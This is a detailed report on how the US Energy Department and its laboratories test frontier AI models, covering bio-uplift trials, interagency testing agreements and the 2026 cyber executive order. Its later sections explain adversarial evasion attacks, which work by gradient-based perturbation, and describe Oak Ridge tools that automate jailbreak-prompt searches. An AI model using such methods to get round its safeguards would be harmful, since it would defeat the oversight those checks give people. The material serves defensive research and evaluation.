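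OpenAI planned to include experienced scientists and novices as participants. The possible tasks were putting foreign genetic material into a host organism, keeping cells alive in culture and separating cells, for example in a centrifuge. These tasks are routine and harmless, but they stand in for more complex work that could have dangerous uses. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved participants' accuracy and their chances of finishing the tasks. Neither organisation specified what the comparison group would use instead of GPT-4o.

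Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) reported that in earlier tests, which covered only written tasks, GPT-4 had given "a mild uplift" in providing information that could lead to biological threats. OpenAI gave mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, as an example of a skill that written tasks don't test, because writing that a sample needs it is much easier than doing it correctly.

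Both organisations linked the study to Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked six months later. The work still went ahead, with money from the laboratory's internal research fund.

### What Los Alamos found

Romero-Severson and colleagues published the results of a pilot study in December 2025, seventeen months after the announcement. Their paper does not mention the announcement, but the laboratory, the company and the kind of task match those in it. Nick Generous, who spoke for Los Alamos in 2024, is also one of the paper's four authors.

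The pilot was much narrower than the plan, testing only novices on a single procedure. In the final version, participants consulted ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, by typing. No results for experienced scientists seem to be public.

Ten Los Alamos employees who had never done this kind of bench work took part. Five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each had to make the bacterium *E. coli* produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. On the first day, participants inserted a ring of DNA into the bacteria and left them overnight on a plate containing an antibiotic that only bacteria carrying the new DNA could survive. On the second day, they grew more of the survivors and switched on the proinsulin gene. On the third, they collected the cells, which were then tested for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer.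 Anyone who failed could try again.

| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Mass spectrometer found proinsulin | 3 | 2 |

These numbers are too small to show much. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would have produced a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to it about 26% of the time. For each of the other two rows, the figure is 50%.

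The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. They still concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most of the internet group eventually managed it. A good test needs a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, and finding one that also resembles a real threat could take many trial runs.

The researchers' observations were more informative than the scores. They had begun with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this error, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

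Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could exploit this weak point by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. That might slow down an attacker, but it would also hinder biology students learning to use equipment such as a centrifuge, and the attacker might find the same instructions in the manufacturer's manual.

They doubt that formal significance tests suit this kind of research, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record every mistake at every step. They offer a rule of thumb for the number of participants, based on how persistent the imagined attacker is. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so AI help that works only once in 100 tries could still be enough. Under this rule, the AI group needs at least 100 people.

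That is on the low side. A group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and it takes about 300 people to reach 95%. A single success also wouldn't show that the AI had caused it. Researchers can learn how AI helps or misleads people by observing them closely, but they need to compare large groups to measure how much it helps.

### A larger trial

Hong and colleagues ran such a comparison in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. DOE had no evident role. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the study and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design.

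| Design | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 laboratory employees | 153 people, mostly undergraduates |
| Time allowed | Two attempts at a three-day procedure | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with unlimited attempts |
| Work | One procedure, with the necessary materials supplied | Five tasks modelling the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence |
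| AI | ChatGPT o1 | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers |
| Help when stuck | Guidance from an expert | None |

The Cambridge participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

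Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. AI made no detectable difference on this measure, but with so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The separate tasks give some reason to think AI helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74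 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Written tests would have been a poor guide to these results, because the models had done well on biology benchmarks but often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half the internet group managed it, so bench skill may be less of a barrier for some tasks than experts assume.

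The results are also becoming dated. Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate, partly because the study did not test AI combined with specialised biology tools. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still describes the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed and the need for hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts. But it adds that software that lets a model plan and use outside tools can make the model more capable, and can enable help that the model alone would refuse to give. Such software could help most with tasks such as DNA assembly, where the 2025 models made errors that a sequence-checking program might catch.

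Studies on this scale cannot keep pace with new models. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running one or a few large studies to find the exact points where AI helps, then using those points to build an automated, simulated test for every later model. The test would resemble the written exam, but its questions would be drawn from what beginners get stuck on.

### The plan for classified tests

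Public studies have to use harmless stand-ins and published information. The memorandum that the White House (2024) issued in October 2024 also called for classified tests, but there is no obvious public record of either the roadmap or the DOE pilot project. This is only weak evidence that DOE missed its 2025 deadlines, since the roadmap was for the President's national security adviser and officials might well keep quiet about a facility for secret weapons-related tests. The instruction lapsed with the rest of the memorandum in June 2026.

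The memorandum also asked DOE and several other agencies to support defensive uses of AI and supercomputers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing medical countermeasures.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

On 30 January 2025, between the announcement of the bioscience study and its results, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Los Alamos would also run OpenAI's models on Venado, one of its supercomputers, for national security research. The laboratory hoped the models would help with threat detection, cybersecurity, disease prevention and basic science. OpenAI said it wanted to support the laboratory's efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

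Venado moved to a classified network that year. By 28 August, according to NNSA (2025), it was running OpenAI's latest "o-series" reasoning models, the family that includes the o1 model in the uplift study. Cleared scientists can ask these models about secret work, as they can with the classified copy of Claude. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that the machine assists research on how plutonium ages, part of its work on the nuclear stockpile. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia share the system.

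The two kinds of work involve some of the same people. By the time of the uplift paper, Generous belonged to the laboratory's National Security AI Office, whose director, Jason Pruet, had welcomed the Venado agreement in January. OpenAI provided the ChatGPT access for the study. The authors thanked two OpenAI employees for technical help and declared no other conflict of interest.

Three days after the date on the paper, OpenAI and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding on AI for science. It sets up a way to share information and leaves specific projects to later agreements. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) lists the models on Venado and the bioscience study as parts of the same growing partnership. It describes the study's purpose but not its results.

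## The Energy Department's place in federal testing of frontier models

NNSA arranged its tests of Claude with Anthropic, and Los Alamos arranged its biology study with OpenAI. The government's wider testing effort goes through a small office in the Commerce Department that deals with most of the leading American AI companies. In 2024 DOE agreed to lead the nuclear part of that effort. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has had the most formal power over federal testing of any official, but the director's task covers only cyber capabilities.

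### The agreement with Commerce

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Department of Commerce dates from August 2024, two months before Biden's national security memorandum. Commerce acted through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement agency, which housed the new AI Safety Institute. The two departments divided the tests by subject and level of secrecy.

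| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, DOE also tests | DOE tests |
| Cyberattack, autonomy, loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

DOE therefore had the lead on nuclear risk before Biden's memorandum instructed it to take that role. The memorandum also filled part of the gap in the bottom row by assigning classified cyber testing to the NSA.

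Besides its nuclear knowledge, DOE's main contribution was facilities for running the tests. It offered to tell Commerce about suitable ones, including supercomputers and classified cloud systems, and to make its "best effort" to meet requests for time on them. Commerce staff with the right clearances could also learn the conclusions of classified tests.

Commerce's main contribution was access to models. It would lead talks with AI companies for both departments, so a laboratory that wanted to test a Google model would normally have relied on Commerce to get it. The agreement left each department free to work with anyone else, and NNSA already had its own arrangement with Anthropic.

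The agreement creates no legal obligations and transfers no money. Each department pays its own costs and can leave on 30 days' notice. Laboratory staff take part at the direction of DOE or NNSA, within the terms of their operating contracts, so Commerce cannot enlist a team at Oak Ridge on its own.

The agreement runs for five years, to about August 2029, unless someone has ended it early. It mentions Executive Order 14110 but rests on the two departments' statutory powers, so Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel it. It also does not fit easily under the "associated guidance" that he rescinded along with Biden's memorandum in June 2026, because it is older than the memorandum. DOE therefore probably still has a formal lead on nuclear testing, but only through an agreement that either side can end in a month.

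### Ten laboratories on a taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group it would chair. The Department of Energy (DOE) listed ten of its laboratories as participants. They included all three weapons laboratories and five from the Office of Science: Argonne, Brookhaven, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. The other two were Idaho, which specialises in nuclear reactors, and Savannah River, part of a site that made plutonium for weapons. The seven DOE laboratories not included mostly study particle physics, fusion, materials or energy technology.

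The other founding members were the Pentagon, including the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to work together to develop new tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. Their work was to cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and other subjects could be added. DOE's laboratories have specialists in nearly all of the named subjects.

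DOE was the largest participant by number of listed members, but the list does not show who did the work. The announcement gave no budget, timetable or division of tasks among the laboratories. An updated version of the DOE announcement, on NIST's website, puts the membership in May 2026 at more than ten agencies but does not name the new ones.

### Commerce's role after 2025

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan hearing charter* (2026), he told it to be the AI companies' main point of contact and to run unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. His examples did not include nuclear risk, which fits the 2024 division of responsibilities.

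A month later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) blurred that division by recommending that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes CAISI's partners as agencies that specialise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks. On this account, DOE was one expert partner among several, even on nuclear matters. But the plan only made recommendations, and Biden's memorandum remained in force for almost another year. The drafters may therefore have seen no need to repeat its nuclear exception.

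### Models with their safeguards removed

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which replaced earlier partnerships. Under the terms outlined in NIST's release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after their public release and do related research with the companies. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

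Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. An ordinary commercial model will probably refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, which is evidence about the safeguard but doesn't show whether the model could give correct instructions. Testing the unguarded version gives a better idea of what someone could get by stealing the model or bypassing its refusals. Keeping that version on a government computer is also dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written about a later testing scheme, warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers.

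The announcement doesn't mention any DOE office or laboratory, but DOE could be involved in two ways. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which DOE could provide. It had offered Commerce such facilities in 2024, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have their own.

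The amount of testing DOE did is much less clear. CAISI's total of 40 tests has no breakdown by subject or agency, and most of the tests were probably not nuclear, given what Lutnick had asked for. NNSA might have run nuclear tests on some of the same models without counting those tests as CAISI's, or it might have tested only a few companies' models, and the public evidence is consistent with either.

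### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Worry about hacking prompted the next change. Anthropic had found that its model Claude Mythos could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and it held the model back while about 150 organisations used a preview to find and fix them. In May 2026 Trump planned to sign an order that asked companies for 90 days' early access to such models. He rejected it hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which asked for 30 days.

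Section 3 of the order, as the White House published it, gave the Treasury, the NSA (for the Secretary of War) and CISA (for Homeland Security) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

The first was a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its own model scored.

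The second was a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as infrastructure operators, receive the model to strengthen their defences. The developer can also help choose these partners, who get the model early, and the public release may come later. Section 3(c) bars using the section to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

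Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objecting that the arrangement is only partly voluntary because a company can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". The order attaches no legal duties to the label, but a company that refused access to a model the NSA had just judged dangerous would be in an awkward position.

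The label is also hard to predict. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows how much computation it will use before training starts, but computation is a crude guide to danger, because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount. A test of hacking ability measures the right thing, but it can be run only once the model exists, and the developer cannot see the pass mark. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests combining the two approaches, with a public screen that lets developers know whether to expect a review and secret tests for the review itself. Export controls have worked similarly for decades, with published limits on encryption key length, for example.

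### Was DOE passed over?

The order names neither DOE nor NNSA. The only phrase in section 3 that could include them is "other agencies, as appropriate".

The omission looks deliberate in some ways. The order is partly about protecting infrastructure, and it mentions "local utilities" as organisations that need help. DOE leads federal cybersecurity work for the energy sector, as the Treasury does for banks, yet the order gives the Treasury a leading role and does not even list DOE among the agencies to consult. NIST, DOE's partner in the 2024 agreement, is on that list. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments compiled by Rosen and O'Brien, Christopher Covino, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the national laboratories have the expertise, test facilities and industry contacts to lead the development and testing of AI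 defences for equipment such as power-grid controls.

The more natural explanation is that the order is about hacking, so it gave the job to the agencies that deal with hacking. It kept the division of work in Biden's memorandum and expanded the cyber side. The order left DOE's nuclear instruction in place, but NSPM-11, Trump's national security memorandum, removed it three days later.

The order left nuclear testing with DOE, but the two documents together gave it much weaker backing than cyber testing. Cyber testing now has a presidential mandate, a deadline and an official who must decide, while nuclear testing has only the non-binding agreement of 2024 and whatever the classified annex to NSPM-11 may contain. Under the published rules, a model that was unusually good at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Theo Bearman, quoted by Rosen and O'Brien,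 wants the definition to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as well as the ability to speed up AI research without human help. The best models tend to be good at many things, so the cyber threshold would probably catch most models that NNSA would want to see, but it would not give NNSA the right to see them.

Under NSPM-11, DOE helps plan an "AI test range" for national security uses, set up exchanges of data and models between agencies, and write basic security practices for government AI. The White House therefore seems not to have forgotten the department, but all of these tasks concern the government's own use of AI.

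NSPM-11 directs agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including testing. Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic had no such exception. Under NSPM-11, if DOE had to drop an AI supplier, it could ask to keep testing that supplier's models for nuclear risks.

Other non-cyber testing has continued outside the order. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with CAISI under a February 2025 agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. The benchmark has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half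 the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The scores don't measure uplift, but the benchmark shows that Commerce still tests for chemical risk. DOE had reserved the right to test in this field too, but Commerce worked with a private company on this benchmark, and the article does not mention a national laboratory.

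### The programme since August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. It had also not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

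Informal reviews had already begun. De Mooy describes a process in June and July, with no published criteria or fixed timetable, in which OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before its public release. About 100 organisations had early access to frontier models, and the government did not say how it had chosen them. An export control order led to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's newest models, beginning in June. Because the order was compulsory, it may have made other companies more willing to volunteer.

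In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. A practical argument for this is that the government can test these models without permission once they are released. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing before release is more valuable for these models than for those that stay on a company's servers. Biden's memorandum had required NNSA to be able to test open-weight models.

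The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that this did not establish that the programme was fully running, or that any company had supplied a model through it. "Access" could also mean using a model rather than testing it. The same article cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA was trying out Mythos on American military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore has an interest in using models for hacking as well as the job of deciding whether they are dangerous hacking tools.

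Secrecy around the framework soon led to a legal challenge. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies on 3 September, along with criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy. A week later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still not public.

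Meanwhile, CAISI was losing its independence. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, about reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish what it could (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's new role, but he argued that CAISI's published work, including its findings of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

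Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre about six months before October. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Department of Commerce, Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

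In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But NIST lists a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, so the publication halt was either partial or temporary.

These changes matter to DOE because it was supposed to reach the companies through Commerce. If the centre's senior staff now answer to the White House, and companies take their most capable models to the NSA first, the 2024 agreement connects a laboratory with the wrong agency. DOE could instead ask the NSA to share its 30 days of access. The order's phrase about other agencies would allow the NSA to agree, but the order does not require it to.

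### The case for independent assessors

Under the order, the NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that this leaves no outsider with the right expertise to catch a mistake. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the models. These organisations work for the government under long contracts but are not part of it. She suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit company MITRE. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

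She favours these centres because they already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. In June, Bearman said that government testers may not be able to keep up with the number of new models, and that qualified outsiders could do some of the testing.

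Liu concedes that another layer takes time and money. Time is probably the greater difficulty, because the government has at most 30 days with a model. If an assessor needed 20 days, officials would have 10 to read the report, question it and decide. Bearman notes that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so the assessors' fees would have to come out of money for other work.

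Another objection is that the government could do the job better itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this argument against a different plan, which would create a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government-run tests could be faster and more independent. This argument is weaker against Liu's proposal, because her assessors already exist and developers do not pay them. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would be choosing and paying the people who check its own agency's work. They would be well placed to catch technical errors, but less able to resist pressure over a decision the Pentagon cared about.

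None of Liu's four candidates is a DOE laboratory, although DOE's sixteen contractor-run laboratories have the same legal status as her candidates. The choice makes sense for a cyber programme that the Pentagon helps to run. But a DOE laboratory would have one advantage over her candidates, because DOE neither sets nor applies the threshold. It could also add the nuclear questions that the order leaves out. However, several DOE laboratories now depend on the companies they would be judging. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer, and thousands of people at Livermore have had access to Claude, so a harsh verdict could damage a relationship that the laboratories' scientists rely on.

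## The laboratories' own research on AI weaknesses

The national laboratories also do their own research on AI models, and they publish far more of it than NNSA does of its tests of models for nuclear risks. They call much of this research "evaluation", which covers three questions: whether a model is useful to scientists, whether someone can attack it, and whether it can help someone do harm. The same model might give scientists excellent advice, be easy to trick into giving bad advice, and be useless to someone trying to do harm.

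### Livermore's testbed for the power grid

Lawrence Livermore and DOE's cybersecurity office (CESER) built a testbed called Mjölnir to find out how easily someone could attack the AI models that energy companies use. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), a user uploads a model, runs a variety of attacks on it and watches the effects. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something else has failed. A utility choosing between two products can see how much more robust one is than the other.

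FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* lists grid operators, vendors and research organisations among the testbed's possible users. The testbed launched publicly in April 2026, but the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) had listed it six months earlier among projects in use or planned. It also fits Biden's 2023 instruction to build testbeds covering threats to infrastructure and energy security, though DOE now credits Trump's AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission.

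DOE's announcement contains no test results, so outsiders cannot tell from it how easy the models used on the grid are to attack. If the department published the weaknesses, vendors would probably not upload their products, and attackers could exploit what they read.

Language models and agents (models that take actions using software tools) are harder to compare in this way, because their behaviour also depends on their instructions, their tools and the system they work in. In July 2026, CESER and Livermore released a second testbed, Stormbreaker, for these models and agents. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one or more of these components and measure the difference. They can also make a task steadily harder to find the point at which the model fails, which is more useful to an engineer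 than an average score. For example, a utility might ask an agent to find one faulty sensor in a simulated substation, then ten, then ten while other sensors send false readings.

CESER's wider programme, AI-FORTS, covers defence against attackers who use AI, the use of AI for defence, and the protection of the energy sector's own AI systems, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* described four projects that Sandia leads under the programme. One, STAISYS, will put AI into emulated energy systems, simulate attacks and estimate the damage statistically. The other three mainly build AI tools that detect or respond to attacks on the grid. Sandia gives goals for all four projects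 but no results yet.

### How to turn a minivan into a sports car

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker makes a model give the wrong answer by altering an input so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong with it.

Suppose each photo has 10,000 pixels. The model multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. It answers "minivan" if the total is above zero and "sports car" if it is below. A photo of a minivan has a total of 0.8. The attacker changes every pixel's brightness by only 0.01, making it lighter or darker depending on which lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by 0.0001, so all 10,000 lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the model answers "sports car".

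Real image models are more complicated, so the attacker uses calculus to estimate how each pixel affects the answer, makes a small change, and then estimates again from the altered photo. Researchers call a common version of this *projected gradient descent*. "Projected" means that the software cuts back any change that exceeds a preset limit.

*Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to demonstrate a tool from Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research. The user chooses an image model, uploads a photo of a minivan, marks the bumper as the only area the attack may change, sets "sports car" as the target and runs the attack. The tool displays the original photo, the altered one and the difference between them, so the user can adjust the settings and try again. The paper reports that the attack succeeded, though its text gives the altered photo's label as "minivan",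 presumably by mistake.

They built Lantern because they think the usual way of measuring such attacks is unrealistic. Researchers typically run one attack on a large set of images and report the percentage that fool the model. A real attacker may need to fool it only once, with one particular image, and can keep changing the settings until something works. If each setting had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Attempts on the same image are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a 2% success rate would still offer little reassurance.

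A second demonstration attacked a face-recognition model. With the default settings, the altered photo looked suspiciously noisy once the limit on changes exceeded 0.1. Changing how the software measured the size of a change, along with other settings, made the attack much less visible. Young and colleagues give no success rates for either demonstration, so the paper shows how to look for weaknesses but not how common they are.

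### Oak Ridge's automated search

The Oak Ridge centre studies attacks on AI in many fields. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* mentions satellite imagery, drones and the systems inspectors use to detect nuclear proliferation. The centre's Lantern tool helps a person design one attack by hand, while its newer tool, Photon, automates the search for attacks and runs it on a supercomputer. *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reported Photon's introduction in March 2026.

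Oak Ridge adapted Photon from DeepHyper, software that searches for the best settings for a neural network. Photon instead searches for the settings that make an attack most effective. It starts with published attacks, refines the ones that work and keeps looking for others. Many copies run at once and share what they find, without a central program to direct them. The search ends when it can no longer make the target model perform worse.

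Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports that Photon, running on the Frontier supercomputer, can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour. These prompts are designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. A person trying one a minute would need 125 eight-hour days to try that many. Photon also kept 1,920 of Frontier's processors busy more than 95% of the time, which is difficult on a machine of that size.

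These numbers measure the speed of the search. Oak Ridge does not name the models it tested or report how many of the prompts worked, and a thousand successful prompts might all exploit the same flaw. A successful jailbreak shows only that a safeguard failed, not that the model's answer was correct or dangerous.

A model can also fail without an attacker, because a hardware fault can flip one of the bits (ones and zeros) that store its parameters. The effect depends on which bit flips. In a common 32-bit format, one flip changes the number 0.5 by less than a millionth, while another turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Earlier research had found that neural networks tolerate random flips well, but it had mostly studied models that sort inputs into categories. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest, tested commercial-scale language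 models and found that they are not truly resilient, even though measures such as overall accuracy may suggest that they are. One plausible reason is that a language model generates each word from the words before it, so an early error can spread.

### Argonne's tests of a research assistant

Argonne has published the most detailed work on whether models are useful to scientists. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) combines four kinds of test, from quick exams to records of real work.

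| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 4,425 questions based on 885 astronomy review articles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 85.0% correctly and GPT-4o 80.4% |
| Open-ended problems | 80 scientific programming problems | Leading models solved only 7.7% |
| Supervised trials | An expert works through a research problem with several models | On one problem, GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key idea and o1-preview needed one |
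| Recorded use | 180 conversations between Argonne researchers and o1-preview | 59% of the researchers thought such models noticeably improved productivity |

The models are now about two years old, so these scores matter less than what the team learned about testing.

Good questions were hard to produce. For a separate test covering five sciences, 140 experts helped write and check questions, and the collection reached 980, including 260 written by an AI model. By the time of the paper, reviewers had assessed 317 questions and accepted 254, or 80%. Cappello and colleagues cite an acceptance rate of about 25% as a sign of the difficulty, but that figure includes the 663 questions still awaiting a decision. Disagreement among reviewers is better evidence, since only 61% agreed about whether to accept questions that had several reviews.

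A small version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 20% on the accepted questions, no better than guessing among five options. The paper concludes that its test is harder than a well-known rival. This is partly because the question-writers could try out their questions on models such as Llama 3 and submit the ones that were hard enough, which makes the test especially hard for Llama 3.

The supervised trials were more realistic but had problems of their own. In one, the models had to find a way to save copies of an AI system during its training without slowing the training down. Perplexity Pro, which searches the web, did best, partly because it found a solution that researchers had published a few months earlier. Finding that paper would help a scientist, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could solve a problem with no published answer. The apparent progress from GPT-4o to o1-preview is also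 hard to interpret, because Argonne had given o1-preview extra instructions for scientific work.

Such trials take a lot of labour. The first three produced about 100 prompts and 250 pages of testing and analysis. Recording everyday use takes less, so on 1 November 2024 Argonne asked its researchers to bring their own problems to a session with o1-preview. Afterwards, 51% compared models like it to a PhD student or postdoctoral researcher, but only 21% thought such models produced notably novel solutions. Another AI model then reviewed 125 of the conversations and rated o1-preview weak at designing experiments, reasoning about causes and using evidence. Cappello and colleagues treat this analysis as a trial of the method, because AI judges make mistakes and tend to rate too favourably.

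The team also tested whether models give consistent answers. GPT-4 performed worse on most of its chemistry datasets when the researchers wrote the same molecules in a different but equivalent notation.

### The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam

On 28 February 2025, nine laboratories held a much larger session, the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam". According to OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*, about 1,500 scientists worked on more than 4,000 research questions and entered more than 20,000 prompts. Their subjects included weather prediction, cybersecurity for the grid and nuclear forensics. Brookhaven participant Paul Baity spent the day writing code for a physics problem, according to Plata and Yazak's *It's Time to Jam*. From earlier use, he thought ChatGPT was good at small programming tasks but sometimes made mistakes.

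The laboratories planned the event at least partly as an evaluation. Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* announced that participants would gather data on how models performed on realistic tasks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory said the purpose was to systematically evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic expected the scientists to evaluate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that week, for research and national security uses.

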